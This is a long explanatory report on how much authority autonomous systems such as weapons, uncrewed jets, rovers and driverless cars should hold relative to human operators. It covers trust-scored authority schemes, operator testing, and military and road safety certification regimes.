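Aborting by default suits weapons better than flight, because a weapon can usually just not fire.

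Stricter consent rules for firing are less effective against harm that builds up over many steps, because they don't control the earlier steps. By the time the pilot decides whether to permit firing, the jet's software has chosen where to search, which contacts to track and which to show the pilot. Each choice may have been harmless, but together they determine what the pilot can see and judge.

### When there is no time to judge

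Refusing to fire is not always safe. If a missile is seconds away from a crewed ship, pausing and then not firing could kill the people the weapon was there to protect. In a memo dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the memo updated a September version that left the rules for operational use unchanged. The memo is evidence that delay can do harm, but it mainly concerns approvals that take days or weeks, not a pause of a few seconds before firing.

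Whether a system should fire or hold when nobody answers depends on what it might hit by mistake. Let p be the chance that a contact is a real attack, A the deaths if a real attack gets through, and W the deaths if the system fires at something harmless. Holding fire costs fewer lives on average when

p × A < (1 − p) × W

Suppose p is 0.8 and a successful attack would kill 20 people. (The figures are invented.)

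| If the contact is harmless, it is | Deaths if wrongly hit | Expected deaths from holding | Expected deaths from firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An airliner | 150 | 0.8 × 20 = 16 | 0.2 × 150 = 30 |
| A small drone with nobody aboard | 0.1, from debris | 0.8 × 20 = 16 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |

At the same 80 per cent confidence, the calculation supports holding fire in one case and firing in the other. It leaves out the legal difference between soldiers and civilians, but it helps explain why the directive exempts supervised defence only against equipment. Oktenli's idea of matching consent to the stakes also supports this distinction, although he reserves independent action for reversible steps, and shooting something down is irreversible.

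A pause also achieves little if the person approves without thinking. In July 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but sailors under stress reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain approved the shot. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew. The Patriot system had misidentified the aircraft as a missile, and the battery's crew fired because they believed they were defending themselves.

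The Vincennes case suggests that a person is not always the better judge, since the computer's data were right. The Patriot case shows that people can also accept a machine's mistake when they have little time to question it. Oktenli does not discuss rushed approval, but his default might encourage it, because an operator who knows that the shot will be cancelled without a response may approve it before checking.

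For defence against fast attacks, commanders can decide in advance whether to allow fire. They might switch on a supervised defensive mode only for a set period and area, after checking that no airliners are due. This protects the people aboard a ship without a pause before each shot, but nobody judges the individual contact. The safety of an airliner that strays off its route therefore depends on the software, or on a supervisor who reacts in time. The case for a pause is much stronger when an attack can wait, such as a strike on a parked vehicle near a hospital.

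### Proving that a person judged

Engineers can test a consent step like any other gate. The property to test is that whenever the system releases a weapon, an authorized person has consented to that target within the previous t seconds. Engineers can withhold consent, send it late or send it for a different target, and check that the system does not release the weapon in any of these cases. Passing every test shows that the consent mechanism works, but not that the person who gave consent understood the situation.

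This difference is hard to see in the wording of the rules. Under the directive, reviewers verify that the equipment, training and procedures allow people to exercise judgment. The Senate draft would go further and require the Department to "ensure personnel exercise" it. But nearly all the safeguards in the draft are features of the equipment, such as displays, records and a means of stopping an attack. An operator could have a weapon with all of these features and still approve each request within a second.

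There is no accepted measure of how well an operator reviews the software's targets. Counting correct decisions can favour an inattentive operator over a careful one. If the software is right about 98 targets in 100, an operator who approves everything is also right 98 times. A careful operator who refuses 90 per cent of the wrong targets, but also 10 per cent of the right ones, is right only 90 times.

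A better trial would plant wrong targets among the right ones and compare how often people refuse each kind. The next table shows a hypothetical exercise with 50 wrong targets and 150 right ones.

| Operator | Wrong targets refused | Right targets refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Refuses half at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Examines the evidence | 90% | 10% | 80 points |

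The difference separates operators who use the evidence from those who ignore it. But a quarter of the targets in this exercise are wrong, so participants soon learn to be suspicious. An operator who has seen the software make no mistakes for a month may behave quite differently. Tests of how drivers take over control have the same weakness. Tracking the operator's eyes with a camera would not solve it, because an operator can watch steadily without exercising judgment.

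The trial also works only for questions with a known answer, such as whether a contact is an airliner. There is no known answer to whether the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and experienced military lawyers can disagree about it. An examiner could ask operators to explain their reasons, but there is seldom time for that in the few seconds before a shot.

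NSPM-11 gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI, to be reviewed before any publication. Its definition of controllability covers monitoring and correcting a system, which testers can check, but the memorandum sets no test for the person doing the monitoring. An approving authority can still require evidence that the operator has enough time, information independent of the software's recommendation, and real freedom to refuse. It could also require operators to reach a minimum score in exercises with planted errors, and repeat the exercises whenever the software improves, because operators who rarely see a mistake have less reason to look for one.

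## Authority computed from measured trust

An exercise with a minimum score tests an operator before the mission. Some researchers would also measure the reliability of the sensors and the operator during the mission, and let the software's authority fall and rise with it. In the earlier worked example of the jet, a confidence figure set the authority level, but the source of that figure was not explained. The hard part of trust-proportional authority is calculating such a figure and showing what it means.

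In this section, "trust" means a number calculated from evidence about equipment and people. Robotics researchers also use the word for a person's attitude to a machine. *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (2023), for example, describes robots that adjust their autonomy using a model of how their human partners' trust changes. People may keep trusting a robot after an enemy has faked its position signal, so the two kinds of trust need separate measurements.

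### Earlier work on adjustable autonomy

Research on adjustable autonomy studies machines that change their own level of autonomy during a task. The related field of adaptive automation studies systems that move work between person and computer as conditions change, often according to the person's workload. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) review several rules for handing a decision to a person. Some systems handed over the decision when doing so had the higher expected benefit, some whenever uncertainty was high, and others when a mistake could do serious harm or the software lacked the ability to decide. A rule based only on trust in the sensors is closest to the uncertainty rule.

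Experience with office software shows why uncertainty alone is a poor guide to who should decide. Scerri and colleagues gave the members of a research group software assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered meals. An early version learned when to ask its user for a decision, then waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting when the time ran out. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

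The team's solution was to calculate the value of a decision made at time t as its expected quality minus the cost of waiting:

value = EQ(t) − W(t)

The assistant weighted this value by the chance of getting an answer at each moment. It could plan a sequence of actions, such as asking the user, then delaying the meeting, then deciding alone. Users could also forbid particular actions.

In an invented example, the jet's own choice of route is worth 70 points, the operator's is worth 95, and each second of delay subtracts 2. If the operator takes 5 seconds to answer, the operator's choice is worth 85, so the jet should refer the choice to the operator. If the answer takes 15 seconds, it is worth only 65, so the jet should choose the route itself, even though its sensor data is equally uncertain in both cases.

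Gharib and colleagues also set autonomy without a running score. In their overtaking example, they set the driver's autonomy by fixed rules about what the driver can see and control.

### How HMAA calculates authority

Burak Oktenli, whose proposals for weapons consent include a pause before firing, has also designed a scheme that turns trust directly into authority. He calls it the Human-Machine Authority Architecture (HMAA). Oktenli, in *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, a research proposal to DARPA, gives the formula

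A = A_base × G(τ) × D(Δτ) × τ

The table applies it to two cases with invented values.

| Factor | Meaning | Sensors mostly agree | Suspected deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| A_base | Starting authority, before the deductions for sensor trust | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| G(τ) | A gate that depends on the current level of trust | 1 | 0.6 |
| D(Δτ) | Damping that depends on how much trust has changed | 0.95 | 0.7 |
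| τ | Trust in the sensors, from 0 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A | Resulting authority | 0.68 | 0.19 |

In the second case, sensor trust is about 38 per cent lower but authority is 72 per cent lower. Trust enters the formula three times: directly, through the gate and through the recent change in trust.

HMAA then assigns one of four levels. The proposal applies them to a small wheeled rover.

| Level | Authority | Maximum speed |
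|---|---|---|
| A3 | Full autonomy | 100% |
| A2 | Restricted | 50% |
| A1 | Minimal, return to home | 25% |
| A0 | Revoked | Motors disabled |

Hysteresis and a dwell time keep the level from changing too often. According to the project's web page, *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed*, the rover loses a level when τ falls below 0.6 and regains it only above 0.8. Trust also falls quickly and recovers slowly. People can behave similarly. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) cites an experiment in which participants were slower to return to automation after it became reliable again than they had been to stop using it.

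The web page also describes a guard that allows at most two level changes in any 10 seconds. If that limit covers reductions, and the rover drops one level at a time, a rover that has just fallen from A3 to A1 could not reach A0 until the 10 seconds had passed. Limiting only increases would be safer.

### Where the trust score comes from

A companion program called SATA supplies τ. In the DARPA proposal, SATA combines evidence from several sensors by the Dempster-Shafer method, which can leave part of the belief based on each source unassigned. Oktenli prefers this method to Bayesian ones because it needs no prior estimate of how likely an attack is.

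Suppose one check on the jet's position puts 0.8 of its belief on "genuine" and leaves 0.2 undecided. Another puts 0.1 on "genuine" and 0.7 on "faked", and also leaves 0.2 undecided. The method multiplies each belief from one check by each belief from the other. "Genuine" and "faked" contradict each other, so their product, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, counts as conflict. The standard rule discards the conflict and rescales the remaining 0.44. Of that, 0.26 supports "genuine", which gives

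0.26 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.59

Two checks that flatly disagree have produced a middling score, so the designer must use the conflict as a separate warning. Oktenli treats high conflict as a sign of deception, and the rover's design penalises any sensor that contradicts all the others. But an attacker who deceives every sensor consistently creates no conflict, so τ stays high.

A March 2026 report, *Sensor Attestation and Trust Anchoring (SATA)*, instead calculates τ from a chain of cryptographic records that show whether somebody has tampered with a sensor or replayed old data. This helps against a network attack, but a genuine camera covered in mud would still pass. A τ of 0.8 could therefore mean either that the sensors broadly agree or that their recent records are mostly in order, and the same limit on authority would not suit both.

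### The claimed results

Oktenli reports 350 simulated runs across seven scenarios with deliberate faults or attacks.

| Design | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| HMAA with SATA | 3.4% |
| Simplex switching | 18.7% |
| Single threshold | 42.3% |

These are the author's own figures, and no independent team appears to have replicated them. The comparison with Simplex also needs care, because these scenarios corrupt the sensor data that a Simplex switch depends on. A trust score might work better as an addition to Simplex, so that the switch acts earlier when the sensor data looks unreliable.

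For the physical tests he proposes, Oktenli counts a command as unsafe if it exceeds the speed or turn rate allowed at the current authority level. Driving a rover into a person within those limits would not count as unsafe. A simple limiter that enforced each level's maximums would record no unsafe commands, even if the software judged trust badly. If the simulations used the same definition, their results measure how well each design obeyed its own limits, not how much harm it prevented.

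The physical tests, so far only proposed, would consist of 75 rover runs, 15 in each of five scenarios. Oktenli would accept an unsafe rate up to three times the simulated one, so the rover could pass with a rate of about 10 per cent if the baseline is 3.4 per cent. The proposal describes the rover as operational, but *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* (2026), a record dated 21 March, lists its assembly as still in progress, and neither document gives results from hardware.

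Oktenli also reports that a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified design can reach, examined 48,751 states and confirmed eight safety properties. Such a check can rule out errors in the switching logic, such as a rise in level without the required dwell, but it cannot show that τ is correct because it takes the trust values as given.

The design has also changed between documents. *HMAA — Hierarchical Mission Authority Architecture* (4 March 2026) describes five tiers instead of four levels, with operator quality, confidence in the context, environmental threat and sensor trust as inputs. The paper's evidence comes from simulations and 10 fixed test cases, and it lists formal proof and hardware tests as future work. An approving authority would have to establish which version the model checker examined before giving its result any weight.

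### One number for different doubts

Because the score is a product, a low score doesn't show which factor caused it. Suppose one jet has an overloaded operator, which gives it a starting authority of 0.45, and perfect sensors, which leave that number unchanged. Another has an alert operator and a starting authority of 0.9, but doubtful sensors halve it. Both jets score 0.45 and get the same level of authority.

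The jet with good sensors should rely less on its operator, and the one with doubtful sensors should rely more. The rule in Oktenli's Modern War Institute article, which returns decisions to a person when trust falls, suits only the jet with doubtful sensors. Keeping the scores separate would let a designer choose a response to each problem.

Multiplication also makes authority depend on how many things the designer measures. Two factors of 0.9 give 0.81, but five give 0.59. Adding three monitors that each score 0.9 could therefore lower the jet's authority by a level without any new sign of danger.

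### The calibration problem

A monitor's score is calibrated if it matches how often the condition it watches holds. When the monitor reports 0.8, for example, the condition should hold 80 per cent of the time. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) show in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* that multiplying such scores gives the probability that all the conditions hold, but only if the conditions are independent and every monitor is perfectly calibrated.

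Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each work 90 per cent of the time and fail only in fog, which disables both. If the car needs both, multiplying their probabilities gives 0.81, which is too low, because both work 90 per cent of the time. If the car needs only one, assuming independence gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, which is dangerously high, because the correct figure is still 0.9. HMAA's factors cannot be independent, since three of them depend on τ, so an authority of 0.68 is not a 68 per cent probability of any event.

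Ruchkin and colleagues first prove that a vehicle is safe under stated assumptions, such as those about its starting position and sensor noise. They then build a monitor for each assumption, correct each monitor's scores against recorded outcomes, and combine the corrected scores. The correction can penalise overconfidence more heavily than excessive caution.

They tested the method on a simulated car climbing a hill and on an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. For the car, the two monitors' scores differed from the actual rate of safe outcomes by 29 and 24 percentage points on average, while the product of the scores differed by 13. For the underwater vehicle, the product differed by 11 points, about the same as the better of the two monitors. Combining scores can therefore help, but in the worst score band the product still overstated the chance of safety by about 18 points in both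 studies.

### Why "motors off" is not a general fallback

Disabling the motors stops a rover on level ground, but a jet without thrust has to glide and a multi-rotor drone falls. The lower speed limits do not suit jets or motorway cars either. A jet that cruises at 200 m/s and stalls below 70 m/s would stall if the A1 limit held it to a quarter of its cruising speed, 50 m/s. A motorway car slowed from 130 km/h to a quarter of that speed would be travelling at about 33 km/h among fast traffic.

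Returning home at A1 is also weak as a fallback because navigation may depend on the sensors the system has just stopped trusting. A jet with a faked satellite position could fly to the wrong place. Its fallback needs either a separate source of position or a manoeuvre that does not require one, such as holding height and heading.

*Authority-Governed UAV Autonomy for Contested Environments* (Oktenli, 2026) adapts the scheme to aircraft and adds a recovery stage for severe loss of trust. In 250 runs of a browser simulation, the adapted system detected a collapse in trust in under 200 milliseconds, then took about 150 more to change the authority level. A jet flying at 200 m/s would cover up to 70 metres in the combined time. The timings come from a simulated clock, so real hardware could be slower.

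*Cognitive Authority Recovery Architecture (CARA)* (2026) uses a second score to restore authority in four phases after a lockout. The score is based on five kinds of evidence, including the operator's confirmation and the time since the lockout. This is more cautious than restoring full authority as soon as τ recovers, but verified flight software still has to keep the aircraft flying in the meantime.

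### Is current practice all or nothing?

Fielded systems contradict the claim in Oktenli's proposal that practice today is "fully autonomous or fully manual". Airbus fly-by-wire airliners step down through several modes and lose automatic protections as sensors or computers fail. Auto GCAS takes over from the pilot only for a recovery.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how sensor agreement can affect authority. Its MCAS software pushes the nose down when the aircraft seems close to a stall. The original version relied on one of the two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the airflow, and could act repeatedly. False readings led to two crashes that killed 346 people. *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes* (Curran, Kennings and Shin, 2024) describes how Boeing's redesigned version compares both sensors and does not activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The new version acts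 only once per event, and the pilots can override it.

The redesigned MCAS has a simple trust test, but the test only switches the function on or off. None of these systems adjusts authority continuously according to measured sensor trust, so Oktenli's narrower claim that no fielded system does so may still be right.

Curran and colleagues offer some support for the broader idea of changing authority with the situation. They object that Boeing's redesign always favours the pilot, who may be causing the stall, and that both sensors could agree on a wrong value because they face the same conditions. In simulation, their alternative chose between pilot and software according to the circumstances and could recover the aircraft in a wider range of cases than either Boeing version.

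### What a certifier would need

A certifier needs evidence linking each range of scores to a probability of harm at the level of authority those scores permit. The next table gives an invented example for an aircraft.

| Score | Share of flight time | Harmful failures per hour in this range | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 95% | 1 in 10 million | 0.95 in 10 million |
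| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4% | 1 in 1 million | 0.40 in 10 million |
| Below 0.6 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.00 in 10 million |

The overall rate is 2.35 failures per 10 million hours. Curran and colleagues report that US regulators required a hazardous MCAS failure to occur less than once per 10 million flight hours, so this aircraft would not meet such a requirement. More than 40 per cent of the harm comes from the 1 per cent of the time when trust is lowest, and developers also have the least data for those periods.

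Current calibration methods are far too coarse for this purpose. A score that is wrong by 10 percentage points can help rank situations, but it cannot distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10 million from 1 in 1,000.

A developer could avoid part of the problem by using the score only to reduce authority below a ceiling that the certifier has already approved on other evidence. The vehicle would then be no less safe than that approval assumed, even if the score was too high. A score that was too low could still cause harm by making the vehicle slow down, turn home or hand over control at a dangerous moment, so the certifier would need evidence for each lower level of authority and for the changes between levels.

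## How each sector approves a system

An air force approves aircraft it will own and operate, so it can accept a known weakness and tell its crews to avoid the conditions where it matters. A road authority deals with vehicles a company will sell to the public or operate among people who never agreed to take part. This difference explains much of how the two sectors divide the work of approval.

### Clearing a military aircraft to fly

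The Air Force's technical airworthiness authority, a senior engineer outside the office buying the aircraft, decides whether to approve a design like the uncrewed jet. US military aircraft do not need a certificate from the FAA.

The work starts from a military handbook, MIL-HDBK-516, whose C edition dates from December 2014. It lists airworthiness criteria for everything from structures and engines to software and the carriage of weapons. Each criterion comes with a standard to meet and a suggested way of showing compliance. The handbook is guidance, and the programme's engineers tailor it by dropping criteria that don't apply, such as those for a pilot's oxygen supply, and adding others for unusual features. Once the airworthiness authority approves the resulting list, called the certification basis, the aircraft has to meet it.

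The manufacturer then supplies analyses and test results for each criterion. If the aircraft falls short on one, engineers assess the risk and an official decides whether to accept it. The greater the risk, the more senior that official must be. A flight release lets a prototype fly before the evidence is complete, but limits where, how high and how fast it may go.

The handbook defines airworthiness as the ability to begin, continue and end a flight safely within approved limits. A jet that chases a decoy at a safe speed inside its own airspace is therefore airworthy. Operational testers judge whether its mission autonomy makes good decisions, and its weapons may need the separate senior review.

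The Department of Defense issued DoDM 5000.101, a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, in December 2024. A guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems during development followed in February 2025. Both help a programme plan its tests, but neither sets a passing score for autonomous aircraft.

### What DO-178C adds

DO-178C, published in 2011, is a civil aviation standard, but military programmes often use it to meet their software criteria. It assigns each piece of software a level based on the worst result of a failure. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level E is for software that cannot affect safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

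The levels differ most visibly in testing. Suppose the jet's flight software should accept a command to turn only if it comes from the current authority holder, is fresh, and keeps the jet in its airspace, but a programmer has mistakenly written "or" instead of "and" between the last two conditions.

| Test | Right holder | Fresh | In airspace | Should accept? | Faulty program accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
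| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | No | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Level B requires tests that make each decision come out both true and false. Tests 1 and 2 do that, and the faulty program passes both. Level A also requires evidence that every condition can change the outcome by itself, which leads testers to tests like 4 and 5, which reveal the mistake.

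This method doesn't work on a neural network. The code is mostly multiplication and addition, with few decisions to test, so a handful of inputs may run every line. The network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers set by training. roboticlab.eu's *Intersection of Autonomy with Governance* (2025), university-level course notes, adds that reviewers have no readable logic to inspect and that version control is hard when data determines the behaviour. A separate aviation standard for learned components is still in draft.

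DO-178C also does not assign software a failure rate. Civil rules for large aircraft require each catastrophic failure condition to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, but level A describes only how carefully developers built a program.

### How MIL-STD-882E turns authority into work

MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system-safety standard, was published in 2012 and amended in 2023. It is the only document in either sector that bases the amount of safety work directly on how much authority the software has. Engineers assign each software function to one of five control categories. They combine that category with the severity of the accident the function could cause to get a software criticality index from 1 (most demanding) to 5.

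| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no chance for anything else to intervene safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Controls it, but an independent safeguard has time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3, redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
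| 4, influential | Informs an operator, who need not act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5, no safety impact | Has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they may skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they may also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires no safety work.

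A catastrophic accident is one that could kill or totally and permanently disable someone, or cost $10 million or more. For example, the hazard might be that the jet's mission autonomy steers it into the crewed fighter alongside.

| Design | Category | Index for the mission autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| It steers the jet directly and nothing else can react in time | 1 | 1 |
| One independent monitor can detect the closing path and turn the jet away | 2 | 1 |
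| It only requests headings, the flight software must carry them out, and several independent mechanisms guard against a collision | 3 | 2 |

The single safeguard makes the jet much safer but doesn't reduce the required work. It would reduce the work for a critical hazard, such as one that could cause permanent partial disability, where the index goes from 1 to 2. ISO 26262 allows a larger reduction, because a single adequate checker can let engineers develop the doer to ordinary quality.

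For a learned component, the step from index 1 to index 2 matters more than any other, because index 1 requires code analysis and the component's code doesn't contain its behaviour. Developers therefore have a strong reason to limit the mission autonomy to requesting actions. The demanding work then moves to the flight software and the safeguards, which have their own indexes.

A programme can also leave the work unfinished. At index 1, the software's contribution then counts as a high risk under the standard, and the programme manager must either fund the missing work or seek formal acceptance of that risk. The military can therefore field software that nobody can fully analyse. An approved aircraft may have met all the standard's technical requirements, or an official may have accepted the risk of leaving some of them unmet.

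Because of the cost threshold, crashing a $20 million jet into an empty desert is rated as severely as a death, although a regulator concerned only with the public would consider it nearly harmless.

### Who approves the operator

Britain's armed forces name the people who may accept a risk. *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, describes how the Royal Navy does this through "duty holders", whose seniority determines how much risk to life they may tolerate. Equipment authorities write a safety case to show that a ship or weapon is safe to operate, and training authorities make sure its crew can operate it safely. Civilian roads have a similar split between a vehicle's roadworthiness certificate and a person's driving licence.

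Neither equipment approval nor operator training fully covers an autonomous system. According to Spayne and colleagues, equipment authorities cannot assess a learned model with their usual software grades, and training authorities know how to teach people but not how to check training data. Spayne and colleagues propose a third finding, that a system is "safe to operate itself safely", alongside normal approval of the hardware and training of the remaining people.

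The proposal identifies a real gap in the competence to judge these systems, but its assurance model was still hypothetical at the time of writing and was being tested only through interviews. The research also gives some reason for caution about the people who would apply the model, because in 20 interviews with defence and industry staff, most participants confused automated systems with autonomous ones. Rules for automated driving have already started to merge the two kinds of approval, because an authority now has to judge a vehicle design partly as it would judge a driver.

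### Type approval for the motorway car

A manufacturer that wants to sell the motorway car in Europe applies to a national approval authority. A technical service, usually a testing company, examines the design, audits the manufacturer's safety processes and tests the car on a track and on roads. Germany's authority issued the first approval under UN Regulation 157 in December 2021, for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot. Other countries that apply the regulation must accept such an approval.

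Besides its rules on takeover requests, Regulation 157 has some exact pass-or-fail limits. One concerns a slower vehicle that cuts in ahead. Provided that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than

v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. At a difference of 10 m/s, the limit is about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The car needs 3.5 metres of that for a 0.35-second delay and 8.3 metres to lose the extra speed at 6 m/s². An inspector can check this on a track in an afternoon. A car could pass, however, and still misread a police officer's signals.

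### The driverless taxi in the European Union

Regulation 157 is written for vehicles with somebody in the driver's seat. A driverless taxi comes under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area, travel a fixed route between hubs, or park themselves. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle is free of "unreasonable risk", meaning that its overall risk is no higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service.

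The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, using accident data, the performance of careful drivers and the state of the art. A footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 300 million kilometres at an average of 30 km/h, but the manufacturer may use other measures. The footnote's figure can't be compared directly with aviation's one in a billion, which counts events rather than deaths and applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately.

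The European Commission's rules also limit human authority. A remote operator may not drive the taxi, but may confirm a manoeuvre that it proposes while stationary or, after a minimal risk manoeuvre, ask it to move to a better place at no more than 6 km/h. Passengers must be able to make it stop. A vehicle with both manual and driverless modes may switch between them only when stationary, which avoids the handover in motion that the motorway car depends on.

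Design approval alone does not let a company start a taxi service, because member states can still regulate where and how these vehicles operate. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) explains that since 2022 driverless vehicles have relied on a small-series scheme, which limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year. The regulation takes a first step towards lifting that limit, for automated valet parking. The Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) covers valet parking in vehicles made in unlimited numbers.

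During valet parking, the car may go no faster than 30 km/h and can nearly always stop, so the requirements are strict. The car must avoid every collision with anyone or anything crossing or cutting into its path ahead, and the approval authority, rather than the manufacturer, decides what counts as passing a test.

### The new UN rules

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the same rules for automated driving under two treaties. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, a vehicle approved in one country under the 1958 treaty can go on sale in the other member countries without further checks, but the 1998 treaty, whose members include the United States, Canada and China, has no such mutual recognition.

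UN Regulation 185, the 1958 version of the rules, cannot bind anyone before the end of January 2027, because the United Nations began the six-month period for objections on 30 July. It will fail if more than a fifth of member countries object. UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, which is wrong for this version. The 1998 version, Global Technical Regulation 26, has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into national law.

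Both texts move away from tests like the cut-in formula. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail criteria, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley's commentary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), also notes that the draft has no single performance threshold.

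Requiring a system to match a competent and careful human driver can be stricter than requiring it to match the average driver. Suppose, hypothetically, that drivers overall cause 10 deaths per billion kilometres and competent, careful drivers cause 6. A system that causes 8 would be safer than average but would not meet the stricter benchmark.

In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance, published by UNECE, under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the benchmark. They could compare the system with a reference driver, such as a mathematical model with a fixed reaction time and braking strength. Or they could describe how a careful driver behaves, for example slowing beside a parked bus, and show that the system does the same. A system might pass by one method and fail by the other, and Britain expects both methods to be in use.

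A safety case can cover far more situations than a list of tests, but an authority needs expert staff to find the weak points in one. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements also apply to authorities that receive an approval from abroad, and Britain replied that they apply only to those that grant one. Under mutual recognition, a manufacturer could therefore choose a lenient authority, and the countries that accept its cars would have little chance to notice. Shared guidance should narrow the differences between authorities. The drafting group also plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to UNECE.

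### Britain's named company

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a legal step after technical approval. The transport secretary may authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. Safety principles under the Act must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a named company that remains responsible for keeping the vehicle up to that standard. The company must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. It commits an offence if it withholds safety information from the government or gives false information. If nobody in the vehicle is ready to take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey.

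The Act generally protects the person in the driver's seat, called the user-in-charge, from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The user-in-charge must respond to a takeover request and becomes responsible again afterwards. The Act moves responsibility along with authority more explicitly than the UN rules do, but it doesn't settle whether drivers can reliably resume control in the time they get. The British government has planned to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027.

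### Self-certification in the United States

No US federal agency approves a car before sale. The manufacturer certifies that it meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test cars afterwards, investigate defects and require recalls. Most of these standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and none includes a general test of how well an automated system drives.

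A driverless taxi based on an ordinary car can therefore meet every federal standard without any evidence about its driving software. A taxi without a steering wheel has more difficulty complying because some standards assume the vehicle has one. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* on its research describes a review of how 81 standards apply to such designs. NHTSA can also exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer from particular standards.

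States decide whether and how a driverless taxi may operate. California requires separate permits for testing, deployment and carrying passengers. These permits gave it the power to stop Cruise's driverless cars after the San Francisco crash. Other states require much less, so identical taxis can face quite different scrutiny from state to state.

The new UN text could change the federal part. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA asked the public whether the draft might conflict with US standards. After the vote, each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to begin adopting some or all of the rules, or to explain why it can't. One obstacle is that US law requires safety standards to be "stated in objective terms". A safety case is harder to fit to that requirement than a braking distance, because the reader has to judge whether it is convincing.

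For now, federal oversight depends heavily on crash reports filed after cars reach the road. Companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving and Level 2 systems. In 2026 NHTSA sought permission to keep collecting these reports for three years, with fewer requirements and a sharper focus on critical safety information. Lighter reporting saves companies work, but it also reduces the regulator's main evidence, because these systems don't need prior approval.

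### Four road standards

Approval authorities mostly leave engineering methods to voluntary standards, of which four matter most for automated cars.

ISO 26262, last fully revised in 2018, requires engineers to list the hazards that a malfunction could cause, assign each an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), and develop and test the hardware and software to that level. For an ASIL D requirement, the standard usually sets a target of fewer than one random hardware failure per 100 million hours, but it sets no such rate for software.

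ISO 21448 (2022) requires engineers to find the conditions that trigger errors when nothing has broken, as when a camera mistakes a white lorry for the sky. They must then reduce the known dangers and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable.

ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the whole automated driving system at Levels 3 and 4. Developers who follow it address functional safety, cybersecurity and the limits of sensors and software in a single design and testing process, and keep checking the system on the road. As a technical specification, it is less settled than a full international standard.

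UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a complete safety case. It lists many topics that the argument should address, including maintenance, misuse and encounters with vulnerable people. It also requires an independent assessor and in-service measurements that could show the argument to be wrong. The standard does not specify how safe a vehicle must be.

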